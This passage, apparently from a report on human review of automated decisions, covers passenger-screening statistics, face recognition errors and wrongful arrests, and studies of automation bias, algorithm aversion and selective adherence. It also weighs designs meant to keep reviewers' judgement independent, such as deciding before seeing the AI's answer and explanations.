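The government counts a measure in a search for persons only if officers found the passenger and confirmed they had the right person. A counted measure is therefore good evidence that the match was correct, but weaker evidence that the person was dangerous. The most common measure in 2025 was a targeted check, with 5,408 cases. Another 2,848 cases came from notices for the police to find out where somebody was.

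The news site heise online, in *BKA*, described the success rate for 2024 as very low because 548 million records led to only 1,525 arrests. The rate is low mainly because hardly anyone on a plane is wanted by the police, and also because the airlines send more than three records per passenger on average, so it doesn't show how well the analysts work.

Comparing measures with referrals is more useful. Excluding searches for objects, such as stolen identity documents, there were 22,923 referrals in 2024 and 24,202 in 2025. About 45 per cent of the 2024 referrals and 53 per cent of the 2025 referrals led to a recorded measure. These percentages are rough estimates, because the government may have counted cases in one row and individual hits in the other. The referrals that led to no measure were not all mistakes. Some passengers book a flight and never board it, as the members of parliament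 who asked the questions pointed out, and officers may have failed to find others.

Searches for objects make up about three-quarters of the referrals, and the government has no evaluation of what happened in them. So for most of the hits that analysts passed on, there is no public evidence of whether the analysts were right to do so.

Patterns produced only 3 per cent of cases in 2024 and 2 per cent in 2025. The unit was using 83 patterns in October 2025, one of which had been running since December 2021. The government does not report how many pattern cases remained after review or led to a measure. Those figures matter because the problem of rare targets is worst for patterns, which are used to find people whom the police do not yet suspect. Success in matching names with lists of wanted people does not show that the patterns work.

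The largest gap concerns the roughly 124,000 cases in 2024 and 147,000 in 2025 that analysts did not pass on. Some of these may have been correct hits. The unit could estimate how many by having a second analyst review a random sample without knowing the first analyst's decision, though both might make the same mistake. None of these figures cover people the system never flagged.

### How well people reject a wrong face

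Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. In verification, it compares a person with one stored image, as when an airport gate checks a traveller against a passport photograph. In identification, it compares one image with a database of faces, as when the police try to identify a man filmed by a shop's camera.

Base rates cause trouble in identification because each search makes so many comparisons. Modern systems can keep false matches below one in a million comparisons on good images. At one in a million, a search through ten million faces would produce ten false matches on average. The reviewer would then have to tell the wanted man from ten strangers who closely resemble him.

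Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people reject such lookalikes. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on high-quality photographs of about 2,000 people and selected pairs of different people whom the software scored as highly similar. They then showed twelve pairs to each of 801 volunteers with no training in the task. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers did not see the software's result.

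The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches produced at the loosest thresholds, where between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons gives a false match. They accepted 21 per cent at the strictest thresholds, where the rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A strict threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves the pairs that are most alike, which people are also more likely to get wrong.

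Strict settings appear safer overall, even though they make human review less effective, as Edakoth and colleagues warn. In a million comparisons of different people, about 900 would produce false matches in the loosest range and about 9 in the strictest. At the measured error rates, reviewers would let through about 77 of the 900 and 2 of the 9. The estimates of 77 and 2 are probably too high, because the test used the most similar pairs in each range.

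Reviewers' error rates also varied almost twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate on their own. An agency that compares only the software's accuracy could therefore buy the product whose mistakes its staff are least able to spot.

The volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the true matches, if "not sure" counts as a failure. They may have answered "different" more readily because that was correct for three-quarters of the pairs. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about figures like Germany's, because people who are fairly good at rejecting false matches may also reject many correct ones.

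**Training and experience** do not always make people better at checking the faces a system flags. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Given lists of similar faces from a large database, participants made errors more than half the time with adults and more than 60 per cent of the time with children. Trained passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. One likely reason is that passport officers seldom find out when they were wrong, and people need that feedback to learn from experience.

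Some specialists are much better, and *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes the performance of forensic facial examiners as exceptional. However, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites studies in which even professional examiners were wrong about 30 per cent of the time on simulated searches. Most investigators are not that skilled. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

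### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

In practice, reviewers usually know that the system has flagged a match. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports three experiments in which participants compared two faces shown with a computer's verdict on whether they matched. When the verdict was inconclusive, participants correctly rejected between 40 and 69 per cent of the pairs that showed different people. They generally did worse when the verdict was wrong.

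Stewart and Kukucka tested how people respond to the confidence scores that many systems display. They gave 149 people a picture of a robber and three possible matches, all of them presumably innocent, and randomly assigned the matches scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, people rated the face with the top score 4.2 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.2. But the scores did not affect whom people chose, as the face with each score received about a third of the choices.

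In a second task, the same people saw random biographical details instead of scores. Of those who chose a face, 51 per cent picked the man who supposedly had a record of similar crimes, and only 23 per cent picked the one who supposedly had served in the military. This may mean that a story influences people more than a number, but the first task used white faces and the second black ones, so the difference could have another cause. Also, only 14 per cent of the participants passed the attention check.

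The more worrying result may be that most participants, 74 per cent in the first task and 57 per cent in the second, picked an innocent man. The robber was never among the three men, and participants had the option to say so. An investigator who receives a list of candidates may likewise assume that the right person is on it.

The order of a list can have a similar effect. In an earlier study of fingerprint searches, researchers secretly shuffled the computer's results before giving them to examiners. The examiners were more likely to declare a match with whichever print was at the top.

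### Wrongful arrests and the rule that a match is only a lead

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had matched an old driving licence photograph of him with a blurred image from the shop's camera. The police put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

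In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face recognition search had matched her with an old police photograph, and the victim then picked her out of a line-up. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count, because police forces do not publish how many arrests begin with such a match, and some wrongly accused people may never learn that a match was involved.

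Many police forces have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead and is not enough to justify an arrest. The report that the Detroit detectives received about Williams carried such a warning in capital letters. They did look for further evidence, but what they found was not independent of the match. The software had chosen Williams from a huge number of people because he resembled the man in the video. A witness who then compares his photograph with the same video is likely to notice the same resemblance, so her choice adds little new evidence.

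The lead rule therefore protects people only if it also defines what counts as confirmation. When Williams settled his lawsuit in 2024, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a line-up that directly followed from one. They must first find other evidence that links the person to the crime, such as a phone location or a stolen watch. This applies the principle behind the odds calculation, which is that new evidence reduces the number of innocent suspects only if it would probably have been different for an innocent lookalike.

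### Two people instead of one

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Remote biometric identification covers searches for an unknown person by their face. These reviewers must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule does not cover systems that only verify whether people are who they claim to be, so it does not require two officers at each passport gate. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Authorities in these areas are among the main users of such searches, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect, but it applies only where such a law exists.

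The error rates from Edakoth and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of what a second reviewer might add. An untrained reviewer accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false matches and recognised 67 per cent of the true ones. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would accept only about 4 per cent of those false matches, but both would confirm only about 45 per cent of the true ones. Requiring them to agree would therefore protect innocent people but dismiss more correct matches. Trained reviewers should make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

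The second person will help less than this in practice, because some pairs of faces look alike to nearly everyone. If both reviewers made the same mistakes, they would still accept 21 per cent of the false matches. The benefit also disappears if the second person sees the first one's answer and agrees with it, which is presumably why the Act requires them to check separately.

### Looking for something rare

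People are worse at noticing things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

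The effect can make reviewers too sceptical or too trusting. An analyst who finds that nearly every booking hit is false comes to expect false hits and may dismiss the rare courier. An officer at a passport gate, where almost all travellers carry their own passport, comes to expect true matches and may wave through the rare impostor. Better software can make the second problem worse because reviewers get less practice at finding mistakes when the software makes fewer of them.

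Airports have a partial remedy for lapses in attention among staff who search X-ray images of luggage. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. The planted images make threats seem less rare, which helps keep screeners attentive. They also let managers measure how often each screener misses a threat, which real weapons are too rare to allow.

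The same idea could work for faces. A list of possible matches from a police search is, in a phrase that Stewart and Kukucka quote, "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". In a proper line-up, the police place the suspect among people they know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of those people has made a mistake. In a face recognition list, everybody is a possible suspect, and a wrong choice may go unnoticed. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. An investigator who picks one of these faces is certainly wrong, so the agency learns how often investigators make this mistake.

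A passenger information unit could begin to fill the largest gap in the German figures by planting old bookings of convicted couriers among its current hits and counting how many its analysts dismiss. The unit would need a fair number of tests, because if analysts dismissed 10 of 100 planted bookings, their true rate of wrong dismissals could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent. It would have to remove the planted cases before they reached the airport. It would also have to keep adding new cases, since analysts who recognise the smuggling methods of five years ago may still overlook current ones.

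## When reviewers follow the machine and when they overrule it

A passenger unit that plants test cases learns how often its analysts dismiss correct hits. It would also want to know how often they pass on false ones. Telling analysts to be more sceptical or more trusting will probably reduce one of these mistakes and increase the other.

Following a machine that is wrong and overruling one that is right can both kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because the Patriot missile's automated identification system failed and its operators were used to relying on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. According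 to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Four kinds of mistake

- **An error of commission** is acting on a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it.
- **An error of omission** is failing to notice a problem, or to act on it, because the machine did not flag it.
- **Algorithm aversion** is preferring one's own judgement to a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine does better.
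- **Selective adherence** is following advice when it fits one's prejudices and discounting it when it does not.

Automation bias takes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. A person makes an error of omission only if they could have noticed the problem. A hotline worker who answers every call can hear that a child is in danger even if the computer shows a low risk, but the passenger analyst never receives unflagged bookings and so cannot notice a problem in one.

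Appropriate reliance means following the machine when, and only when, it is right. This is a stricter standard than the one Horowitz and Kahn use, which is reliance in proportion to how well the machine is expected to perform. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer follows it 900 times. That reliance is proportionate, but if the 100 answers the reviewer overrules were all correct, only 800 of the final answers are right. Judging reliance therefore requires knowing which answers the reviewer overruled, as well as how many.

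### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Suppose a system chooses between two answers, such as fraud and no fraud, and a reviewer can accept or reverse each one. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The final answer is right if the system was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the system was wrong and the reviewer reversed it:

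accuracy with review = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The system alone has an accuracy of *a*, so review helps only if the corrections, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the correct answers that the reviewer spoils, *ao*. That gives a limit on wrongful overruling:

*o* < (1 − *a*)*c* / *a*.

The table shows the limit for a reviewer who catches half of the system's errors.

| System's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Limit on *o* |
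|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

To improve the results, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one if the system is 90 per cent accurate, and more than 99 times as likely if it is 99 per cent accurate. If an office buys a more accurate system, reviewers who used to improve the results may therefore make them worse, even if they work exactly as before.

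The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. In the invented passenger example, only 16 of 1,000 hits were correct. An analyst who dismissed every hit without reading it would raise accuracy from 1.6 to 98.4 per cent but would catch no couriers. Where one kind of mistake is worse, the limit on *o* has to be multiplied by the value of a correction divided by the harm of a wrongful override. If a welfare office values saving someone from a false accusation ten times as much as avoiding a wrongful override, the limit for a 99 per cent accurate system rises from 0.5 to about 5 per cent.

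When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer may also replace one wrong answer with another, so *c* should count only changes from a wrong answer to the right one.

### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

The best evidence that workers can catch a machine's errors on the job comes from an accident. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to send someone to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that the authorities would later remove a child from the home, it also labelled the investigation "mandatory", though a worker could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

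The county later found that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. Most of the scores the workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with the ones the workers should have seen, using calls from before and after the county began using the tool.

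The tool influenced the workers' decisions. They still investigated about 45 per cent of all calls, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among calls whose correct score warranted the "mandatory" label. They also avoided many errors of omission by overruling scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, against about 30 per cent of the others. These decisions were well founded, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others they visited.

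Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the calls that carried the "mandatory" label by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all calls that carried it. Some of the families with a mistaken label may have needed a visit anyway, since a score just below the cut-off is also high. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw little sign that workers corrected overestimates.

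The workers may not have recognised that a score was wrong. They could hear the caller and look up the records, and a worker who heard something alarming may have acted on it regardless of the score. They protected many children from the effects of the fault, but the fault remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

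The study is limited because nobody assigned the wrong scores at random and the "correct" score is itself only a prediction. The check against investigators' decisions also leaves out every family the workers chose not to investigate. Still, these were trained workers making real decisions about children, and researchers could not ethically have shown them false scores on purpose.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

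Experiments can vary the advice at random, which the Allegheny study could not do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one such experiment, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers had 528 members of the public do sums against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones did not. Each professional then made twelve choices between pairs of these applicants, and earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. Some professionals had no AI, some had the fair AI and others had the generic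 AI. Those with the generic AI knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and the generic AI equally, but did not follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

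But the biased advice still had an effect. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI, which favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. Records showing that staff often disagree with a system should therefore give an agency little reassurance, because advice that people mostly ignore can still change who gets the job.

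The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices. For example, those who said they preferred men chose more men. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as overriding fair advice to suit one's prejudices, but preferences influenced choices just as much when there was no AI. The experiment therefore shows that fair advice did not reduce the influence of prejudice, which is a weaker finding than selective adherence.

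Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested selective adherence more directly. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference. Dutch civil servants in a further experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the danger.

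Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In their own data from Allegheny County, they found no such difference by race or neighbourhood poverty.

An agency that measures only overall accuracy can miss the harm that selective adherence does to one group. Suppose a system is 90 per cent accurate for every group, and reviewers correct half its errors in each. They also overrule 3 per cent of its correct answers for the majority, who make up 800 of 1,000 cases, and 12 per cent for the minority, who make up the other 200. Review then produces about seven more right answers overall, but the majority gains about 18 and the minority loses about 12.

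### Harsh marks and lenient marks

The direction of a machine's error can affect whether people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether they attributed it to a person or an AI. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that 1,339 teachers took part and that, in one version, work worth eight points had a score of five. The teachers could see which parts of the answer were correct, so they could work out the right mark.

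The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the correct one. When the initial score was too harsh, the revised mark was 22 per cent further from the correct one if the teacher believed an AI had given the score. This belief made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient. Teachers seem to have taken strictness in a machine as a sign of competence, since their views of the algorithm's ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the effect.

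The 22 per cent figure is the size of the remaining error, not the share of teachers who deferred to the AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. A school might well choose teachers like these to supervise its AI.

The Allegheny workers also corrected high scores less than low ones. It would be worrying if reviewers generally let a machine's harsh errors stand, because the person affected may lose a benefit or face an investigation. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who were given recommended sentences that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high and to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. The direction of an error probably affects how reviewers respond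 in most settings, but they do not always let the harsher errors stand.

### Errors that are easy to see and errors that are not

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in an online experiment to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled every error. Each participant checked ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

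Participants judged about two-thirds of these figures correctly. The supposed AI was right in only three cases out of seven (43 per cent), so review helped a great deal. Success depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

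Difficult rules also led people to reject correct answers. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with an accounting distinction, and 79 per cent of participants rejected it. Reviewers who overrule correct answers at that rate can improve only a system that is right less than 56 per cent of the time, even if they catch all its errors.

Some participants had to type in the right value when they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work led people to correct fewer errors, but also to wrongly reject fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the extra work and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for other factors. With a more accurate system, the same extra work might improve the results, because there would be many more correct figures that people could wrongly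 reject. It would also let more of the machine's errors through, which matters if those errors are dangerous.

The AI got the first three tables right for some participants and wrong for others, but this had no meaningful effect on their later answers. Neither did offering a bonus of 75 pence to the most accurate tenth. Participants' attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had described in a survey a week earlier, did matter. Sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. But the test was bound to favour sceptics because more than half the figures were wrong. If the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time, enthusiasts might have done better.

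### Friend or enemy aircraft

Two linked experiments tested people on a task closer to intelligence work. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and its source had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

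Horowitz and Kahn ran the first experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They expected people who know a little about AI to trust it most, because they know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. The results fitted this. People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

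Switching is sensible when the AI's advice is right, so it is not the same as automation bias. The curve shows who is most open to an AI's influence rather than who uses its advice best. Only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the top of the scale.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture for themselves. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of all these rounds and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. A statistical model that adjusted for other differences estimated that, when the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent.

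The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it had not, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may have helped. But the cadets also got 77 per cent of answers right in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the comparison group. The statistical model accounts for this, but other differences between people who choose a military academy and people who do not could also have contributed.

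The other main result needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. But they may have counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already given the answer that the AI then recommended, since this would give about the number of rounds they analysed. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it rather than because they distrusted the AI. The experiment could not test for errors of omission, because participants could change their answer only after receiving advice.

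### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Single experiments point in different directions, so researchers have also combined their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues cited, covered 370 results from 106 experiments, none later than June 2023. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved results when people were better on their own, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better, as the break-even formula would suggest.

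Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) published a new synthesis limited to generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The synthesis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

On average, people working with generative AI did better than people working without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The combination did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this.

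The shortfall is an average over very different tasks, and only a small share of the experiments measured the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers' checks of 30 papers at each stage did not reveal. The benchmark has a more basic problem, because an experimenter can see afterwards whether the person or the AI did better, but an agency choosing between them has to guess in advance.

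### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow a machine more than a human expert, while Kahn and colleagues counted how often people switched to a machine's wrong answer. A reviewer who is too easily swayed by any adviser would show no bias on the first measure but a lot on the second. In most of these experiments, wrong advice misled people and the label "AI" made little difference, with harsh marks the main exception to the finding about the label.

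The experiments also differ in how often the advice was wrong and in what else the reviewer had to go on.

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | What the reviewer had besides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Seldom by much | The phone call and the family's records |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Depended on the models | The same facts that the AI used |
| Goulas and colleagues | Always | The student's work |
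| Beck and colleagues | Four times in seven | The original table and the rules |
| Kahn and colleagues | About half the time | The picture and a guide to aircraft |

The Allegheny workers had information that the tool lacked, which gave them a reason to overrule it in the right cases. The hiring professionals could add only their own preferences to the AI's information, and most of them would have done better to follow the AI. An experiment with radiologists supports this explanation. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them information about the patient's circumstances did.

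Extra information is not enough if people combine it badly. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also counted the same evidence twice, as the Detroit detectives who arrested Robert Williams did, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view although both came partly from the same image. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless doctors can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a doctor or the AI alone than to a doctor with AI assistance.

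How often the machine errs also affects how well reviewers catch its mistakes, as it does for passport officers, who seldom meet an impostor. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be in an office where one answer in a hundred is wrong. In that office, reviewers who wrongly overrule more than one answer in a hundred would also add more errors than they could remove. Both problems make an accurate system harder to supervise, and its remaining errors are likely to be plausible ones, such as a misunderstood accounting rule rather than a misspelt number.

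Experience may explain the rest. The Allegheny workers had learned to judge calls before the county gave them a score, so they knew how to read the records for themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined after the county introduced the tool would have done as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

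## Ways to keep a reviewer's judgement independent

Staff who have always worked with a machine's score may never learn to judge a case without it. Designers have tried many ways to protect a reviewer's own judgement, from hiding the machine's answer for a while to letting a fixed rule make the final decision.

A reviewer's judgement is independent of a machine's if the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong than when it is right. Independence alone does not make someone a good judge, since a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would also be independent.

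### Why shared mistakes go unnoticed

Suppose a machine and a reviewer answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 900 right. If their errors are independent, the reviewer repeats about 10 of the machine's 100 errors. The table compares this with two cases in which their errors coincide more often. The last column gives the accuracy if a third person settled every disagreement correctly.

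| Machine's errors that the reviewer repeats | Both wrong | Disagreements | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 | 180 | 99% |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 95% |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 90% |

In general, if *m* and *h* are the error rates of the machine and the human, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

share of cases in which both are wrong = *mh* + *ρ*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*h*(1 − *h*)).

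The middle row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. The machine and the reviewer are each 90 per cent accurate in every row, so an agency that tests them separately cannot tell which row describes its own case.

People repeat a machine's mistakes either because its answer influences them or because they judge from the same evidence. Most designs deal only with the influence. In the allowance office, an official who records a decision before seeing the software's recommendation still decides from the ten papers it chose, so the missing letter can lead both to the same mistake. To address the problem of shared evidence, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI to focus on information the person is not already using, even if this does not produce the most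 accurate AI.

### Deciding before the machine answers

The simplest design hides the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists. Some saw an AI's findings from the start, while others had to enter provisional findings first. Those who entered their own findings first were no slower, and they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

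Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice gives reviewers some protection from bad advice but also makes them resist good advice. This may be worthwhile if the AI is often wrong. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, even a little extra resistance to good advice can cause more errors than the protection prevents.

The order also matters in open-ended work. Time (2026) describes research in which people who had enough time did worse if they used AI early, partly because they narrowed their thinking too soon and adopted the model's framing of the problem. People who thought the issue through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. An analyst who has enough time might therefore do better to read some of the intercepted messages before asking for a summary.

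An agency can also compare a reviewer's recorded first answer with the final one. If the truth later becomes known, the agency can count how many wrong answers the machine helped its staff correct and how many right ones it led them to abandon.

Deciding first is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision to make them think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One group had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only on request. Overall, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when they were given ordinary advice with an explanation.

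People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who do not. An office that lets staff choose the tool they like best may therefore end up with the one that reduces overreliance least. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 1,000 hits also adds more than eight hours to a review.

### What explanations do

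The most common method is to have the system explain its answer. A feature-based explanation lists the facts that raised or lowered a score. A narrative explanation gives reasons in a few sentences, usually written by a language model, and may not describe how the system reached its answer.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes between the largest improvement an explanation could bring, how much it could add to what the person already knows, and its actual effect on decisions. These distinctions help explain why a technically sound explanation can fail. If a passenger analyst can already see that someone paid cash, an explanation that mentions the cash adds no information, though it may make the score look better justified.

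**Feature-based explanations.** In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants judged each car, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had tampered with some of the AI's input so that the AI was right only half the time.

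On average, each participant changed about one correct answer to a wrong one and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers. Making an initial judgement was therefore not enough to protect people from bad advice.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations affect wrong switches in two opposite ways. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perception was directly linked to fewer wrong switches. But people who found the AI transparent also tended to trust its competence and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were linked to more wrong switches. In their model, the direct link is −0.26 and the links through trust and responsibility total +0.43, so the net effect is more wrong switches.

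This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. The researchers randomly assigned who received explanations, but they measured attitudes with a questionnaire after the task. Following the AI often may have led people to say afterwards that they trusted it. The correlation between receiving explanations and making wrong switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The study is therefore better evidence about who follows bad advice than about the effects of explanations.

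**Narrative explanations.** In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

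Marusich and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase in reliance across the explanation groups seems to have come from cases in which the AI was wrong. The most persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance more than neutral ones did, but they slowed people down. The results on wrong predictions and speed are more tentative because the researchers hadn't planned those analyses in advance.

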